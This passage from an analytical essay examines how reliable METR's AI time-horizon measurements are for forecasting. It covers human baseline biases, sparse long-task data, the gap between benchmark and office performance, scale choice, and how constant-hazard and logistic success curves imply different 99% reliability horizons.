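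METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, which tend to come from faster people. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and two others give up but would each have needed ten. The geometric mean is 2.4 hours for the two who finished and 4.9 hours for all four. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

These errors would change the doubling time only if they differed between short and long tasks, as they probably did on SWE-bench Verified. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks. If it did, and they worked twice as fast as the people who attempted the short tasks, a task recorded as 10 hours would take the short-task group 20 hours. Recorded progress from one hour to 10 would then be 4.3 doublings instead of 3.3, and a measured doubling time of 4.3 months would really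 be 3.3 months.

METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the people it hires know much less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

The data are thinnest for long tasks, which matter most for current models. The January 2026 test set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and as Cotra notes, METR more often had to guess the human times for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose that all 31 take people exactly 12 hours and that a model completes 22 of them. With β = 1 in METR's success curve, its time horizon is

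12 × 22/9 = 29 hours.

But with so few tasks, the model's true success rate could be from 55% to 87%, and its time horizon from 15 to 80 hours. The real uncertainty is larger, because the human times aren't exact and related tasks tend to succeed or fail together.

More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. If two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, METR has to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, and some of the attempts will fail.

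### Benchmark tasks and office tasks

Naam's comparison of forecasts with company data raises a different problem, which more precise measurement wouldn't solve. The data on OpenAI's in-house work come from its *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Naam estimated how each company's models would do on METR's test by converting their Epoch index scores into time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models managed in real work, and 41 times as long for Google's.

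Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. They need tasks that a computer can score as a success or a failure, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

Naam answers the objection that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. Converting the index to task lengths does seem to overestimate them. The conversion gives 26.7 hours for the best model available in September 2026. If that figure is for 80% success, as Naam's comparison requires, it is about four times what METR's results suggest. METR's best measurement two months later was 27 hours at 50% success, which means about 7 hours at 80% if β = 1.

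A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain some of the 133-fold gap between the 26.7 hours and OpenAI's in-house figure of 12 minutes. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because both figures in that comparison are for OpenAI models.

The third objection is that some office tasks may be impossible. An employee might ask for an analysis of data that don't exist, or for a fix to a bug that is in someone else's system. METR's tasks exclude most such cases. A few impossible tasks make a large difference to the time horizon at 80% success. In the table, a model has a time horizon of 27 hours on the possible tasks, with β = 1.

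| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 10% | 22 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 15% | 19 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 19% | 17 hours | 20 minutes |
| 20% or more | 16 hours or less | none |

A better comparison would therefore use the 50% level. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. This suggests a 50% time horizon of about 2.4 hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is still large, but much smaller than at the 80% level.

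Impossible tasks could account for the difference between the two levels. If 15% of OpenAI's in-house tasks were impossible and its models had a time horizon of 3.5 hours on the rest, they would succeed half the time at 2.4 hours and 80% of the time at 12 minutes, as in the company's data. But that would still leave an eightfold gap between 3.5 hours and 27. (A curve that falls more gradually, with β of about 0.56, fits the two in-house figures just as well without any impossible tasks.)

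For forecasting, it matters more whether the gap is growing. A constant tenfold gap would mean that office work lags the benchmark by 3.3 doublings, or about a year if each doubling takes 3.6 months. Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, which would mean that real work is improving on a slower trend, not just with a delay. But the data cover only a few months at one company, and employees may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

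Success rates also differ widely among the tasks averaged together as "office work". Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). In an earlier post, from September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could do this and still fail half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, if some long tasks are easier for it than some short ones.

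Even reliable success on separate tasks may not carry over to whole jobs. Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will keep doing the essential, hard-to-specify work between those tasks. AI now writes almost all the code at many software companies, yet Narayanan says they release software only moderately faster. On this view, time horizons could keep doubling without a matching increase in how much companies produce.

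### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

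AI probably lags on tasks whose results are hard to check, because developers can't easily use reinforcement learning on them. For example, it is hard to reward a model for choosing a good research direction when it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. If most recent progress came from reinforcement learning, a trend measured on checkable tasks will overstate progress on other tasks.

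But models are improving at judgment too. METR rated evaluation designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The bar is apparently lower than being useful to METR's staff. The ratings show that the newer designs are better, but not how fast they are improving or when models will design evaluations that METR would use. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

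This is a serious gap for anyone forecasting automated AI research, which needs both programming and judgment. If judgment is the bottleneck, extending the programming trend gives only the date when AI can do the programming that research needs, and the research itself could take much longer to automate.

### Does capability have a scale?

The problem with METR's ratings may apply to every measure of AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but an extra point on a benchmark could represent a trivial improvement or a huge one. Without an interval scale, Lewis argues, nobody can determine whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling.

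The choice of scale affects the shape of the curve, which is straight on the Epoch index and exponential in hours of human work. Squaring the index would make the same progress appear to speed up, and taking its square root would make it appear to slow down. The models rank in the same order on all these scales.

One possible reply is that hours of human work are a real unit, which people buy and sell. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will complete month-long tasks is asking about hours, and doesn't need to know how much "capability" that takes. This defends the question well but the forecast less well, because the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that equal steps in the logarithm of human time can require very different amounts of improvement.

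Forecasters could also choose a scale only because progress on it has been regular. They would need to believe that the regularity will last, but not that the scale measures anything fundamental. There is some case for choosing time horizons on this basis, since their logarithm has risen fairly steadily for years, though the change of pace since 2024 weakens it. A choice made this way can be justified only by how well past forecasts turned out.

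Some findings don't depend on the scale. A sudden doubling in the speed of progress is still a doubling on any scale that is a smooth function of the original one, because rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor. But a gradual acceleration can become a straight line on another scale. So Lewis's argument is a bigger problem for claims that AI follows a particular curve, such as an exponential or a hyperbola, than for claims that something changed abruptly in a particular month.

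### From 50% success to 99%

A model that fails half the time is of limited use when mistakes are serious or hard to notice, so forecasters also want to know the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to calculate this in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a long task consists of many steps and one bad mistake at any step ruins it. If the risk of such a mistake is the same for every hour of human work the task contains, the AI agent has a constant hazard rate λ, like the Hydra polyps. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

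S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% time horizon. A task of length 2h has a 25% chance of success, and one of length 3h has 12.5%. Setting S(t) to 0.99 gives the 99% time horizon:

t = h × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145h.

With h at 27 hours, this is about 23 minutes.

METR's logistic curve gives different answers. Solved for any success rate p, the formula that METR (2026) uses is

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

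The table compares the two models. β was roughly 1 in METR's original estimates, and a β of 0.6 is close to the value that fits OpenAI's in-house data.

| | Constant hazard | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 90% time horizon | 4.1 hours | 3.0 hours | 42 minutes |
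| 99% time horizon | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | 46 seconds |
| Chance of completing a 167-hour task | 1.4% | 14% | 25% |

All three curves have the same 50% time horizon, but their 99% time horizons range from 46 seconds to 23 minutes. If every time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 99% success on eight-hour tasks is about 16 months away under the constant-hazard model and almost three years away under the logistic model with β = 0.6.

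Nobody has measured which is right. METR doesn't report 99% time horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent tasks of similar length with no failures, more than METR's whole January test set contains. The flat stretch adds another difficulty, because if 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, a tiny change in a model's reliability could move its 99% time horizon from one end of that range to the other.

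Even the 80% figures depend partly on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom separately. If a model improves at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the estimated 80% time horizon can fall even though the model has become no worse at short tasks. METR would prefer a more flexible curve and describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. The full title of *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives the error in 80% time horizons as an order of magnitude.

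### Why mixing tasks makes the hazard rate fall

The constant-hazard model and the logistic can both be right. In METR's logistic curve with β = 1, the hazard rate is 1/(h + t), which falls as tasks get longer. This can happen even if the hazard rate is constant for every kind of task, because AIs fail early on the hard kinds, so successes on long tasks come increasingly from the easy ones. A population's death rate can level off for the same reason, even when nobody's ageing slows down.

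Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a hazard rate of 0.01 per hour, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.2. The hazard rate for the whole set starts at 0.105. On 20-hour tasks, the agent completes 82% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones, and the rate for the whole set has fallen to 0.014.

The 50% time horizon for this mixture is 11 hours. Someone who assumed a single constant hazard rate would calculate a 99% time horizon of 10 minutes, when it is actually 6 minutes, and a 0.2% chance of completing a 100-hour task, when the actual chance is 18%. Ignoring the mixture makes the agent look too reliable on short tasks and far too weak on long ones.

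In one case the two models match exactly. If hazard rates vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with an average of 1/h, the average of e^(−λt) over all the tasks is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

which is METR's curve with β = 1. A good fit for the logistic is therefore no evidence against a constant hazard rate within each kind of task.

METR's results suggest that tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. If repeated attempts at a task were independent and succeeded at the rates that METR's kind of curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share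 was 83%.

A second attempt is much less useful when a model tends to fail the same tasks each time. If failures were independent, a model with a 50% success rate would succeed at least once in two tries 75% of the time. Suppose instead that it always completes a third of the tasks, never completes another third, and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest. It would still succeed half the time on a single try, but a second try would raise its success rate only to 58%.
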